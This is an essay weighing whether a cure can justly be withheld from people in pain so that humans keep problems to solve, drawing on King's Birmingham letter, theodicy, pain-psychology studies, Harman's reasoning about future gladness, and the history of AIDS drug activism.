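In April 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. was in jail in Birmingham, Alabama, for leading a protest against segregation. Eight white clergymen had called the protests unwise and untimely. King replies in the *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that he has yet to join a campaign that was well timed in the view of people who hadn't suffered unduly from "the disease of segregation", and that "Wait" has almost always meant "Never". He also criticizes the white moderate who believes he can "set the timetable for another man's freedom".

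The remark about "Never" applies especially well to delays meant to preserve human challenge. A delay for safety can end when the treatment is safe, and a delay caused by a shortage can end when production catches up. But the value of human challenge doesn't run out, so if it justifies withholding the cure this year, it will justify withholding it every year until the scientists succeed.

King is also right that waiting seems less bad to people who don't have to do it, and people are often poor judges of each other's pain. That is a reason to distrust their timetable, but it doesn't prove the timetable wrong, because a committee of healthy people might get the date right by listening to patients or by luck.

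The comparison has limits. Segregation was an injustice that officials enforced every day, whereas nobody gave the woman her disease, though this difference shrinks once someone withholds an existing cure. Also, the moderates King describes urged delay because they wanted order, not because they wanted Black Americans to have something to overcome.

King also wrote that oppressors never give freedom voluntarily and that the oppressed must demand it, much as John Stuart Mill had thought that a people should win its own liberty. A defender of human challenge might like this view, but the struggle King valued belonged to the people who were suffering, and they wanted it to end as soon as possible. That August, in Washington, he told marchers who had come from jail cells that unearned suffering is redemptive. He was working to end that suffering, though, and he didn't offer its redemptive value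 to the moderates as a reason to wait.

### If God may let people suffer

Theologians have argued about a much older version of this question, asking why a good God who could end all suffering would not do so. One reason believers give is very close to the idea that humans should keep problems to solve.

John Hick, in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), argues that God made humans unfinished and put them in a dangerous world so that they could grow. He thinks virtues that people build through struggle are worth more than virtues God could have given them at the start. He imagines a world in which nobody could get hurt, where a falling climber would float to the ground. People there would not need courage and would have few chances to be kind.

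Hick admits that real suffering often crushes people instead of improving them. He relies on a life after death in which everyone keeps growing until they reach a good end. A health ministry can't offer that, so if the woman dies in year six of her wait, nothing it does afterwards can help her.

Richard Swinburne, in *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), adds that being of use to others is good for a person even if she didn't choose it. A sick person gives others the chance to show compassion and to look for a cure, so some of the good reaches her too. This would partly answer the complaint that the people who suffer aren't the ones who get the meaning. But the woman is of use to the scientists only because someone is keeping the cure from them, much as a locksmith could be made useful by locking people in.

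Swinburne also limits who may make such choices. He thinks God may make them because God gives people their lives and everything good in them. Parents have a small share of that right over their own children, but nobody has it over a stranger. Even if Swinburne is right about God, his argument does not justify such choices by a government or a company that owns an AI system.

Marilyn McCord Adams, a philosopher and Episcopal priest, thought that defences like these appeal to the wrong kind of good. In *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999), she discusses evils, such as torture and slow starvation, that are so bad they give a person reason to doubt whether her life could be a great good to her on the whole. Adams argues that it isn't enough for such an evil to improve the world in general. The good has to reach the life of the person who suffered and make the suffering part of something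 good for her, since pleasant years afterwards would leave the suffering as pointless as before. She thinks only closeness to God could do this.

Challenge-based delay does badly on Adams's test because the researchers get most of the good. The woman gets her cure in year ten, but without the delay she would have had it in year one, so the cure can't make up for the waiting. Any pride she took in the researchers' achievement would be a good in her own life, but a very small one beside ten years of severe pain. Adams meant her test only for horrors, so it doesn't rule out leaving people some mild troubles.

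In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan tells his brother Alyosha about a little girl whose parents beat her and shut her in a freezing outhouse overnight, and he says that no future harmony is worth her tears. He asks whether Alyosha would agree to build a world in which everyone is happy if he had to torture one child to do it. Alyosha says no. Ivan then asks whether the people in that world would accept happiness on those terms, and Alyosha again says no.

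We could ask the researchers Ivan's question about the happy people. Most of them would probably be horrified to learn that the cure had sat in a computer for ten years while their patients were in agony. Their work may give them purpose only as long as they don't know the cure exists. But Ivan's refusal makes a poor rule for governments. Someone who would never let one child suffer for any benefit to others couldn't build a road, because traffic will injure some children. Ivan also isn't one of the sufferers, and he has only read about some of the children he speaks for.

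Yudkowsky calls his theory of fun, which includes the argument in *Free to Optimize*, the "fully general reply to religious theodicy", that is, to attempts to explain why God permits evil. He accepts that freedom, responsibility and self-reliance matter, but argues that the present world is badly designed even for promoting them. He grants that a benevolent superintelligence might ignore a request for a banana. But someone designing a world full of good challenges would be unlikely to include dementia, which takes away the ability to meet them. A defender of delay has the same difficulty. Today's diseases came from evolution and bad luck, not from a plan to help anyone grow, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were the right problems to keep.

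### When may a public body make patients wait?

None of this gives people in pain a veto, because other people sometimes stand to lose just as much. In another of Frick's examples, which Rüger discusses, rescuing a trapped miner would use up money that could make the mine safer for a hundred others, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the trapped man, even though this would mean two more expected deaths among the others. But if there were a thousand others, and so twenty expected deaths, he thinks his own theory may favour the trapped man too much, and that at some number preventing the greater loss of life should take priority. Unlike the researchers, the others in the mine stand to lose their lives.

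Being in pain doesn't make someone right about policy either. The woman knows better than anyone what a day of her disease is like, but she has no special knowledge of whether a drug is safe or how an AI system might go wrong, and other patients may disagree with her. Courts don't let victims choose the sentence because of an old rule that nobody should judge their own case. That rule also excludes the researchers who would enjoy the challenge, because they have a stake too.

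Someone has to decide, and public bodies already do. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence judges which treatments are worth the health service's money, and some patients go without drugs that would help them. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed the best-known conditions for making such decisions legitimate. The body must publish its reasons, and fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources. Patients must be able to appeal, and the body must be willing to revise its decisions. Someone must also enforce these conditions.

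A ministry of human challenge could publish its reasons and hear appeals, but it would have trouble giving reasons that patients could accept as relevant. When a patient can't have a drug because the money will treat three others, she can see that she would want the same rule if she were one of the three. The ministry couldn't give that reason for withholding the cure for the nerve disease, because the cure isn't scarce and nobody else goes without treatment if a patient gets it.

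Governments fund opera houses, museums and Olympic teams while patients wait for operations, so they already let some people suffer a little longer for things that enrich other people's lives. This may be the best argument for treating delay as ordinary politics. The two cases differ, though, because money spent on an opera house is money that a hospital can't have, whereas withholding the cure saves nothing. Curing all the patients also wouldn't end the opera, and might leave more money for it.

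Challenge-based delay can't let each patient choose between waiting and taking the cure, though that would be the simplest way to respect them. Once patients can have the cure on request, nobody needs scientists to find it, so a patient who agrees to wait for the sake of human achievement accomplishes nothing unless all the others agree too. If some refuse, someone has to overrule them or claim to know that they would have agreed if they were better informed.

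## Does the judgement made before, during or after pain count most?

The same patient may agree to pain before it starts, refuse it while it lasts and approve of it once it is over. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, found this pattern in childbirth. He questioned 18 women about a month before they gave birth, in early labour, in active labour and a month after the birth, asking each time how much they wanted to avoid labour pain and how much they wanted to avoid anaesthesia.

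Before the birth and in early labour, the women preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, their preferences suddenly shifted towards avoiding the pain. A month after the birth, they again wanted to avoid anaesthesia the next time they gave birth.

This may be the closest thing to a direct test of whether people in pain will go without relief for something they value. The pain was severe and relief was available. Many women think an unmedicated birth is worth the pain, partly because they do it by their own effort, but the preferences of the women studied still shifted towards relief once the pain was bad. Some women refuse the drugs because they worry about the baby, and their choices are weaker evidence on this question.

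The comparison with labour is limited, though. Labour usually lasts hours and ends with a baby. The achievement is the woman's own, and she can change her mind by telling the midwife. A closer match would be a hospital that had the anaesthetic but kept it from her for ten years so that other people could experience inventing it. If women give up a challenge of their own after some hours of severe pain, we would expect few of them to put up with years of it for someone else's challenge, although this is an inference from 18 women in very different circumstances.

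It also matters why they changed their minds. Christensen-Szalanski proposed that people care less about distant events, and that their concern rises sharply as an event gets close. In active labour the pain has arrived, so women want anaesthesia. Afterwards, the next birth may be years away, so they again prefer to avoid it. The economist George Loewenstein prefers to explain such reversals by the hot-cold empathy gap, in which people tend to misjudge when calm what they would want in pain, and when in pain what they would want when calm. In early labour the women still wanted to avoid anaesthesia, although the worst pain was probably only hours away, which fits the empathy gap a little better.

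Or perhaps nobody made a mistake, just as a marathon runner can long to stop at the thirtieth kilometre and be delighted at the finish without having misjudged anything. *Enduring Pain for Money* (Read and Loewenstein, 1999) reviews earlier studies in which people usually rated a pain about the same later as they had at the time. In one careful study, women remembered their labour pain as worse than it had been. So the women in Christensen-Szalanski's study may have remembered the pain accurately and decided that avoiding anaesthesia was worth it. This reading most helps a defender of delay.

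### What people accept before they have felt it

Read and Loewenstein tested the empathy gap on 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois. Most of them held a hand in water at 2°C for 30 seconds while screwing a nut on and off a bolt. A control group saw the bucket but didn't touch the water. Everyone then considered fifteen offers of $1, $3 or $5 for keeping a hand in the water for between one and nine minutes. They believed that one of their answers, picked at random a week later, would count.

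People who had felt the water accepted 4.2 of the fifteen offers on average, and people who had only seen the bucket accepted 9.9. Yet the two groups gave almost identical ratings of how intense and distressing the pain was or would be. A healthy person may therefore describe a pain quite accurately and still agree to far more of it than someone who has felt it. This is a problem for any survey that describes the nerve disease to healthy people and asks whether they would wait ten years for the cure.

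The experiment also tested which part of a pain people forget. Psychologist Howard Leventhal had proposed that pain consists of information about a sensation and an emotional response to it, and that distracting people removes more of the information than the distress. So Read and Loewenstein told some people to attend to the cold and distracted others by telling them that they were in a test of manual dexterity. Distracted people accepted 2.6 offers if they chose immediately afterwards and 5.6 if they chose a week later. Among people who had attended to the cold, the wait made no significant difference (4.7 offers immediately and 3.9 a week later).

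Read and Loewenstein conclude that people can remember having been distressed without feeling any of the distress again. If that is right, the woman with the nerve disease could describe her pain accurately a year after the cure but no longer feel what made her desperate to end it. However, the two distracted groups had only 37 people in total, and the pain of a cold hand is very different from the pain of a disease.

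How soon the pain would come also mattered. When people came back a week later and chose again, this time for ice water that same day, most groups accepted fewer offers. Even among those who had never touched the water, the number accepted fell from 9.9 to 8.1. So Christensen-Szalanski's explanation probably accounts for part of the change in childbirth.

The same error can affect the rules that calm people write for others. *What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein, 2011) reports four experiments in which people judged whether particular interrogation methods were torture. People who were feeling a mild version of the pain that a method causes were more likely to call it torture or unethical than people who felt no pain.

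That difference alone doesn't show who was wrong, because pain might make people exaggerate. The fourth experiment tested this and found that the difference arose because people without pain underestimated how bad it was. Nordgren and colleagues worry that the people who set legal standards for torture are usually comfortable when they do so. Most people who would set the length of a delay are comfortable too. However, the pain in these experiments was mild, and someone in agony might still overestimate how bad it is.

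### Does illness look worse from outside?

For many illnesses, healthy people make the opposite mistake and think life with the illness is worse than patients do. Researchers often measure this with a time trade-off, in which they ask people how much life they would give up to be healthy for the rest of it. If you would accept eight healthy years in place of ten years with an illness, a year with the illness is worth 0.8 of a healthy year to you.

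Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, asked 414 patients in four American hospitals how much of a year of life they would give up to have excellent health. On average, the patients valued a year in their present health the same as 9.7 months in excellent health. Fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet 69% would give up at most one month.

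Bostrom used this study against the idea that a life is more or less full at seventy. It also suggests that outsiders shouldn't assume a sick person is desperate. The researchers asked relatives and other surrogates to guess the patients' answers, and about one in five overestimated the time the patient would give up by at least three months. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up slightly less time than before.

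These answers suggest that delay would harm some patients far more than the average patient. If a year of illness is worth 81% of a healthy year to the average patient, a ten-year wait takes away the equivalent of about two healthy years. But 6% of the patients would rather have had two weeks or less of excellent health than a whole year as they were. For them, a ten-year wait would be about as bad as losing more than nine and a half healthy years. People in acute suffering are more likely to resemble this 6% than the average patient.

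The sample also left out many people in the worst condition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 21% of the patients were in pain at least half the time, but the researchers excluded hospice patients, and Tsevat said they didn't want people who were terminally ill. The question was also about giving up life for good health, which a free cure wouldn't require, so someone who refused to trade a month of life may well be delighted to accept the cure.

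Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010), in *Trading years for perfect health*, analysed a national survey of older Americans and found that respondents considered ten years in imperfect health to be worth 6.86 years in perfect health. Those who rated their health lower were more willing to give up years, as we would expect if the sickest have the most to gain from relief.

People who have had an illness may not judge it reliably afterwards. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 567 people from the general public and 195 people who had received a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. Surgeons had since restored normal bowel function in 100 of the colostomy patients.

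The former patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than the current patients did, and about as low as the public did. Smith and colleagues suggest that they relied on a theory of what a colostomy does to people rather than on accurate memories. Alternatively, the two groups of patients may have differed from the start, since someone who expects surgeons to reverse a colostomy has less reason to get used to it. Either way, people looking back on a hardship can rate it worse than people living with it do, so people don't always forgive their past suffering.

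People adapt to many conditions, but pain may be harder to get used to and harder for others to see. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) asked 2,656 American internet users to make time trade-offs for a description of either mild or severe chronic pain. People in severe pain rated both conditions worse than people with no pain did.

By contrast, *Patient versus general population health state valuations* reports that 483 Dutch patients with low back pain valued their own health at 0.73 on average, while the public's values for the same conditions averaged 0.63. Patients with chronic back pain also gave higher values than the public. But the Dutch patients were judging their own health, while the Americans were judging a description, and a value of 0.73 suggests that many of the Dutch patients were not in severe pain.

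Some of the disagreement may arise without anyone being mistaken. *It must be awful for them* suggests that people judge an illness from their current state. A healthy person sees it as a loss, while a patient sees it as normal life, from which a small improvement can matter a lot. *Relative importance of the EQ-5D five dimensions among patients with chronic diseases* reports that patients in South Korea considered pain and anxiety more serious than trouble with washing, dressing or everyday tasks, which differs from the public's priorities. If that difference holds elsewhere, healthy people deciding which problems to leave unsolved might underrate the ones that patients most want solved.

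### Does suffering make people better?

Many survivors of terrible events say they gained something, such as closer relationships, greater appreciation of life or a sense of their own strength. Psychologists call this post-traumatic growth, meaning positive change that comes from struggling with a crisis. *A phenomenological exploration of work-related post-traumatic growth among high-functioning adults* puts the share of trauma survivors who report some growth at between 30% and 80%.

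These reports are the most natural evidence for retrospective endorsement, because they seem to show that a patient who waited ten years for relief might be glad of the wait. But the standard questionnaire, which the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun published in 1996, doesn't let people report that they got worse. The lowest answer is that the crisis changed nothing, as Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth* explains. Tedeschi and colleagues later developed a version that includes negative changes, but fewer researchers use it.

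A better test is to measure people before and after a trauma. Frazier and colleagues (2009), in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, gave undergraduates questionnaires about areas such as relationships and appreciation of life, then repeated them two months later. In between, 122 of the students went through a traumatic event. The growth these students reported was generally unrelated to the change in their answers. Those who reported more growth had also become more distressed, which suggests that some of them were trying to cope by finding a benefit.

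Two months is short, and students who have just had a bad term may grow later. However, *Illusory posttraumatic growth is common, but genuine posttraumatic growth is rare* (Boals, 2023) reviews more than two decades of research and reaches the conclusion in its title. In ISSEP's *Do we really know if adversity makes us stronger?*, a researcher who has studied the question for ten years considers it unresolved whether adversity causes lasting improvement. *Guilt, shame, and fear in relation to posttraumatic growth through psychological flexibility*, a paper on dating violence, warns that people who report a lot of growth may still be afraid, ashamed or unsafe.

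Even real growth would only weakly support a delay. People also grow when they recover, fall in love or learn a trade, and the woman with the nerve disease would have had ten more years for such things if she had received the cure immediately. We would need to know how she would have changed without the wait before crediting it with her growth.

Interviews with survivors also leave out everyone who died waiting. If the risk of death is constant, as assumed earlier, only about seven of every 1,000 people with an average of two years left would live through a ten-year wait. Even if all seven were grateful, we would learn almost nothing about what the other 993 would have said.

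Asking people afterwards raises another problem. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues found that people remember a pain mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. So someone might prefer to repeat two minutes of intense pain followed by a minute of moderate pain, rather than the two intense minutes alone, because the longer episode ended more gently. Read and Loewenstein found, however, that length mattered a great deal when people were deciding about future pain.

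Delaying relief prolongs pain. If memory works over years as it does over minutes, which is uncertain, a patient who waited ten years for relief may remember the disease much as she would have after one. Her judgement in year eleven, once she was free of pain, would then leave out most of the extra suffering she had objected to in year one.

### Would her later gladness justify the wait?

Even if the woman's growth is real and she is glad, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that this wouldn't show the wait was right. We often decide what to do by asking what we will be glad of later. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes staying in to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema because she knows she'll be glad tomorrow that she did. That seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old could use the same reasoning to conclude that she should have a baby now, since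 she knows she would love the child and wouldn't wish him away.

Both arguments seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position then to know the facts or judge what is valuable, you should have that preference now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and a future self who knows at least as much is a bit like an expert.

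Harman thinks preferences are different because they can reasonably depend on whom we love, which changes over time. At thirty, the young mother may accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited to have children, and still reasonably prefer the life that has her son in it. She doesn't yet have this reason at fourteen, when she has no son to love. Harman makes the same argument about parents who decide not to treat a baby's deafness and later love the deaf adult their child has become. Her claim that they should have chosen the treatment is much more controversial, but her argument against the principle doesn't depend on it.

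Harman also applies this to hardship. You might know that a terrible experience later this year would give you lessons and character traits that you could reasonably value afterwards. It could still be unreasonable to want the experience beforehand.

Suppose that in year four of her wait the woman meets her future husband at a pain clinic. In year eleven she wouldn't swap her life for one in which scientists never delayed the cure and she never met him. That preference is reasonable, but it gives nobody a reason to withhold the cure in year one, before she has met him. If she had received it then, she would probably have formed other attachments and been glad of those.

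A defender of delay might reply that she would be more strongly glad about the life with her husband. Harman argues that the worse choice can produce the stronger gladness. In her example, Mary has four children, is only just coping, and knows that a fifth would make her and the other four considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would love it intensely and be unable to bear the thought of its not existing, while if she didn't, she would feel only mildly satisfied at having been prudent.

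Harman accepts some reasoning from future gladness. When she stays in to work on the paper, she'll be glad because it was the better choice, so her gladness is good evidence. Gladness isn't good evidence if it comes from misleading information, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. A patient who is glad of a ten-year wait could easily be glad for one of the last two reasons. Her gladness would count for more if she were glad because the wait had made her life better than an early cure would have, but it would be very hard for her to know whether that was so.

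Someone could object that Harman has shown the principle to fail only where love is involved. She replies that once a general principle is shown to be false, we have no reason to trust it elsewhere. That seems too quick, since a narrower version might be true. But a narrower version would help little here, because a person's character and attachments can easily change in ten years.

Pain that is over also matters less to us than pain still to come. In an example Harman takes from Parfit, you will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday you would prefer Sunday's. But if you woke on Sunday unable to remember whether you'd had Saturday's operation, you would hope that you had, because then it would be over. Harman thinks both preferences can be reasonable. In year eleven, the woman may likewise be at peace with her ten years of pain because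 she doesn't have to live through them again.

People who have waited for relief can still help others decide whether to wait. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman considering motherhood can rely on what mothers tell her about it, even if she can't imagine it herself. Harman also discusses the objection that parents may be unreliable witnesses because they are so glad their own children exist. Someone considering a long wait would therefore do better to ask former patients what the years were like than whether they are glad they waited.

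### Which judgement should decide?

A judgement made before the pain has some advantages. A healthy person can think about her whole life and what she wants it to contain without pain distracting her. We also often respect such judgements. A pregnant woman may ask her midwife to talk her out of anaesthesia if she requests it later, and the midwife isn't obviously wrong to try, at least for a while. The case for trying is stronger if the woman has given birth before and the goal is her own.

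A person who agrees to the ten-year wait while healthy is in a weaker position to judge it, more like the people who saw the bucket of ice water but hadn't touched it. This weakens the argument that people could agree to delay before anyone knows who will fall ill. They might sensibly accept a one in 800,000 chance of the nerve disease because the chance is tiny, but they might also accept it because they don't appreciate what the disease would be like. Their agreement still has some value, but we should trust it less as the pain gets worse and the wait gets longer.

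People in pain know what it feels like, but pain can affect their choices. *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* (2017) reports an experiment in which 107 people made decisions about money while researchers applied painful heat to their forearms. People in pain were more likely to choose a smaller sum immediately over a larger sum later. *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* (Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues, 2009) found that how much people would pay to avoid a pain depended strongly on how bad their other recent pains had been. A patient's estimate of what relief is worth to her may therefore be unstable, and a doctor should be careful about letting someone in agony agree to a dangerous operation.

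Neither finding gives much reason to doubt her refusal to wait so that humans keep problems to solve. Impatience is a mistake when it makes someone give up a larger benefit later. Here the cure is the same whenever she gets it, so she gives up very little by taking it now. She also doesn't need to decide how much her relief is worth, because the cure is cheap and nobody else goes without it. If waiting would get her a safer drug, her impatience would be a much better reason to question her answer.

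Her pain also varies over the 3,650 days, so someone could ask her on her better and worse days, and again after a few months, which nobody could do with a woman in the middle of labour. If she refuses every time, the hot-cold empathy gap can't easily explain her refusal. If she agrees every time, we should believe her. But her agreement in year one can't settle what she may refuse in year six, whereas the women in childbirth were free to change their minds within an hour.

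Being glad in year eleven may matter a great deal to her, and perhaps she will forgive the people who made her wait. But they have to decide in year one, when they can only predict that, if she lives, she'll be glad.

The hardest case would be a patient who agrees to wait on her good days and refuses on her bad ones. On a good day, she might even ask her doctors to ignore what she says on a bad one. If the cure would ruin a goal of her own, there would be a case for honouring that request, at least for a few days. But if she would be waiting ten years so that researchers keep a problem to solve, it seems better to give her the cure the first time she asks, since at worst she would later regret being cured.

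## What have seriously ill people said and done when told to wait?

On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in Rockville, Maryland, and police arrested about 175 of them. Many had AIDS and didn't expect to live until the agency approved the drugs they had read about. One of them, the artist David Wojnarowicz, wore a jacket asking people to drop his body on the FDA's steps if he died of AIDS.

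The AIDS activist group ACT UP protested that many patients would die before drug trials finished. The FDA had approved one AIDS drug, AZT, in 1987, and others normally needed years of testing. Officials wanted full trials to show that a drug worked and wouldn't kill people, not to keep problems for humans to solve.

Some patients in AIDS drug trials wouldn't wait either. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes participants who had a chemist test their capsules for the drug, and others who shared pills so that nobody went without. A patient on a placebo forgoes a possible treatment so that researchers can learn something. This is about as close as ordinary medicine comes to leaving a woman uncured for the scientists' sake. The AIDS trials had a much better justification, since the results might save other patients, and some people still refused. Many others took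 their placebos and stayed in the trials, but they probably had less reason to talk about it.

The protesters wanted faster testing and earlier access, but most didn't want to abolish regulation. *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (Harrington, 2001), a collection of activists' papers, quotes the ACT UP member Jim Eigo telling a federal committee in 1989 that he and his friends had no wish to die from unsafe drugs. ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) set out twelve principles for a new testing system and proposed a "parallel track", which would let people who couldn't join a drug's trial get the drug while the trial was still running.

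The protesters got much of what they asked for. Later in October 1988, the FDA announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening illness, which officials had been working on before the protest. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, backed the parallel track in 1989, and Harrington says that 16,000 people took the drug ddI through it. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which let it approve a drug based on a promising laboratory result, such as a rise in CD4 immune cells, if the company promised to prove later that patients benefited.

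### The patients who asked for slower approval

Mark Harrington had HIV and had fought for these changes, but came to think that drug companies were exploiting them. In April 1992 he represented patients on the FDA committee that reviewed Roche's drug ddC. He saw no convincing evidence that it was safe or effective. But thousands of people were already buying it underground, in pills that contained anything from no ddC to ten times the recommended dose. After a long debate with other activists, he decided that his job was to represent the community and voted to approve ddC for use with AZT.

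A year later, a trial found no evidence that adding ddC to AZT worked better than AZT alone for people who had already taken AZT. Harrington had put what patients wanted ahead of his own judgement of what was good for them, and they were disappointed with the drug. According to Harrington, Roche also never did the follow-up studies it had promised. Early in 1994, Harrington's former lover died of AIDS after more than four years with the disease. Harrington writes that his own immune system was still fine, but he no longer wanted to go along with the majority.

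By then he belonged to the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which had split from ACT UP. Roche was preparing to ask for accelerated approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Its main evidence was a trial in which 302 people took one of three drug combinations for 24 weeks. The amount of virus in blood cells fell at least tenfold in 44% of the people taking saquinavir, AZT and ddC, 22% of those taking AZT and ddC, and 9% of those taking saquinavir and AZT. The trial was too small and too short to show whether saquinavir helped people live longer.

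It was also unclear whether the dose was high enough. Roche hadn't tested saquinavir up to the highest dose people could tolerate, and most of the drug didn't seem to reach the bloodstream. Besides failing to help, a weak dose could let the virus become resistant to saquinavir and to better drugs of the same kind.

In June 1994, Treatment Action Group (TAG) and three other AIDS organisations asked the FDA not to invite Roche's application yet. TAG's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* argues that approving a poorly understood drug leaves patients with no safe choice. People who refuse the drug may lose years of life if it works, while those who take it waste time and money, and may die sooner, if it is useless or harmful.

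The group wanted a much larger trial instead. *Protease Inhibited*, an article in the HIV magazine POZ, puts its proposed size at 18,000 people. Another POZ article explains that the trial would test whether adding a protease inhibitor to ordinary treatment delayed AIDS or death. TAG's Gregg Gonsalves complained that nobody could say when a patient should start AZT, switch to ddI or stop.

Many other patients were furious. Roche faxed the letter to activist groups around the country, and Harrington recalls that TAG became the most unpopular AIDS organisation in America. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported that approval might otherwise come within months. Someone with very little time left could reasonably think that other people with HIV were risking her life by sending the letter.

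Harrington later called it a mistake not to have consulted more people before sending the letter. But he also thought the activists who demanded every new drug were unusual because they had good doctors and the latest information. Most people with HIV had neither, and many didn't want expensive, toxic drugs that might do nothing. Both sides claimed to speak for patients, but neither had held anything like a vote among them.

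TAG also tried to shorten the wait for the people whom waiting would harm most. *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for INVIRASE Brand Saquinavir* (Harrington, 1995) repeats four conditions that TAG listed in September 1994 for supporting accelerated approval of a protease inhibitor. Good trials had to be under way that were likely to show whether patients stayed well or lived longer. The evidence on immune cells and the virus had to be favourable, and the evidence on safety had to be acceptable. The company also had to run an expanded access programme, giving the drug to some patients before approval. POZ's *Kissy-Kissy* (1995) reports that by February 1995 the quarrelling groups had made enough peace for leading AIDS organisations to petition together for expanded access to saquinavir.

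So even the patients who argued for slower approval wanted the sickest people to be able to get the drugs without waiting for it. But the three companies developing protease inhibitors enrolled only about a thousand people each in their early access programmes, because they needed most of their small supply for the trials.

The FDA approved saquinavir in late 1995. Two stronger protease inhibitors, ritonavir and indinavir, followed within months. Harrington argues that if saquinavir had gone on sale in 1994, thousands of people would have developed resistance and then failed to benefit from the stronger drugs. That seems plausible, but he was defending his own decision, and we can't test what would have happened. He also reports that in May 1996, Roche released evidence that even saquinavir lengthened the lives of people with advanced AIDS when they took it with an older drug.

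About 50,000 Americans died of AIDS in 1995, and some of them might have lived long enough to get the stronger drugs if they'd had saquinavir earlier. If we assume a constant risk of death, as in the earlier calculations, someone with an average of two years left had about a 53% chance of dying during an 18-month wait. Someone with an average of ten years left had about a 14% chance, and had more future treatment to lose if the virus became resistant. Waiting could therefore have been right for the second person and terrible for the first.

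### Did anyone wait for the sake of the search?

TAG's members accepted a wait because they expected it to lead to better treatment. All four of their conditions concern evidence or access, not who makes the discovery. The FDA approved ritonavir almost immediately after a trial that TAG had helped to design showed that the drug halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. Harrington counts this as a success and does not suggest that he wished the problem had lasted longer.

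Some clinical trial volunteers come a little closer to accepting such a delay, because they join mainly to help people who will fall ill later. They give up something for research that may never benefit them. But they want the research to succeed, and they would be appalled to learn that the researchers had known the answer all along. As soon as a trial shows clearly that a drug works, researchers are expected to stop giving people the placebo.

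Whether people accept a trial also depends on what it offers them. In the saquinavir trial, every participant received at least two active drugs, and only 10 of the 302 took less than 80% of their study treatment. Sick people may be willing to contribute to knowledge if they don't have to go untreated, so it would be unfair to conclude from the pill-sharing in earlier trials that they don't care about it.

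AIDS activism did give people a very hard problem to work on. Much of Epstein's book is about how patients without scientific training taught themselves virology and statistics until researchers had to take them seriously. The film historian Vito Russo, who had AIDS and died in 1990, told a crowd in 1988 that people would one day hear how a brave group had fought the disease, and how some had died so that others might live.

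The end of the emergency was hard for some survivors. Spencer Cox, who helped design the ritonavir trial, later set up an institute to study problems such as depression and drug use among gay men. Grief and trauma probably explain more of those problems than the loss of a worthwhile fight. Even if that loss explained a good deal, it would be a reason to help survivors find something else to do, and it would be very surprising if they wished the drugs had come later.

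The activists also had some experience of waiting for other people's benefit. Harrington accuses Roche of refusing to open early access programmes for ddC and saquinavir until just before approval, to build up demand for a licence. He says this held people with advanced AIDS hostage to the company's commercial needs. If he is right, patients went without a drug because their need for it was useful to Roche, and they responded with protests and an underground market.

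Harrington's complaint was that Roche could use the wait because people were desperate. Someone waiting so that scientists can have a meaningful job could make the same complaint, though they might be less angry at the scientists than Harrington was at Roche, because human discovery is a nobler purpose than profit.

### What very ill people will risk

People with fatal or very painful illnesses other than AIDS have also often tried to get treatments before the evidence was complete. In the United States, patients can ask the FDA to let them take an unapproved drug, and the agency allows about 99% of requests. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets people with life-threatening illnesses take some experimental drugs without asking the FDA, but the agency's yearly reports list only a few drugs used this way.

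The small numbers don't mean that patients are happy to wait, because a company can still refuse to supply the drug, and most patients who could use the new law could also use the older route. When a company did offer an AIDS drug called d4T before its approval, in the early 1990s, 27,000 people enrolled. Like most people who face such a choice, they had few alternatives.

Abigail Burroughs, a student with head and neck cancer, tried to get experimental drugs before she died in 2001, aged 21. Her father founded a group that sued the FDA, arguing that dying patients had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed the earliest safety tests. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2007. By then the FDA had approved one of the drugs she had wanted, cetuximab, for cancers like hers.

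Waiting seems cruel in that story, but patients who don't wait may take a drug that doesn't work. In 2008, an Italian team reported a small study of ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people and usually kills them within a few years. None of the 16 patients who took lithium had died after 15 months, compared with almost a third of those who hadn't taken it. Other people with ALS persuaded doctors to prescribe lithium without waiting for a larger trial, and recorded their symptoms on the website PatientsLikeMe. In *Nature Biotechnology*, Wicks and colleagues (2011) matched 149 of them with similar patients who hadn't taken lithium and found no effect on the disease after a year.

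Those patients refused to wait and did their own research, running a kind of experiment on themselves. What they learned was useful, though it was bad news. Anyone who values people solving their own problems should admire this. Many sick people would like to work on the cure themselves, as these patients did, and withholding a finished cure wouldn't let them do anything they couldn't already do.

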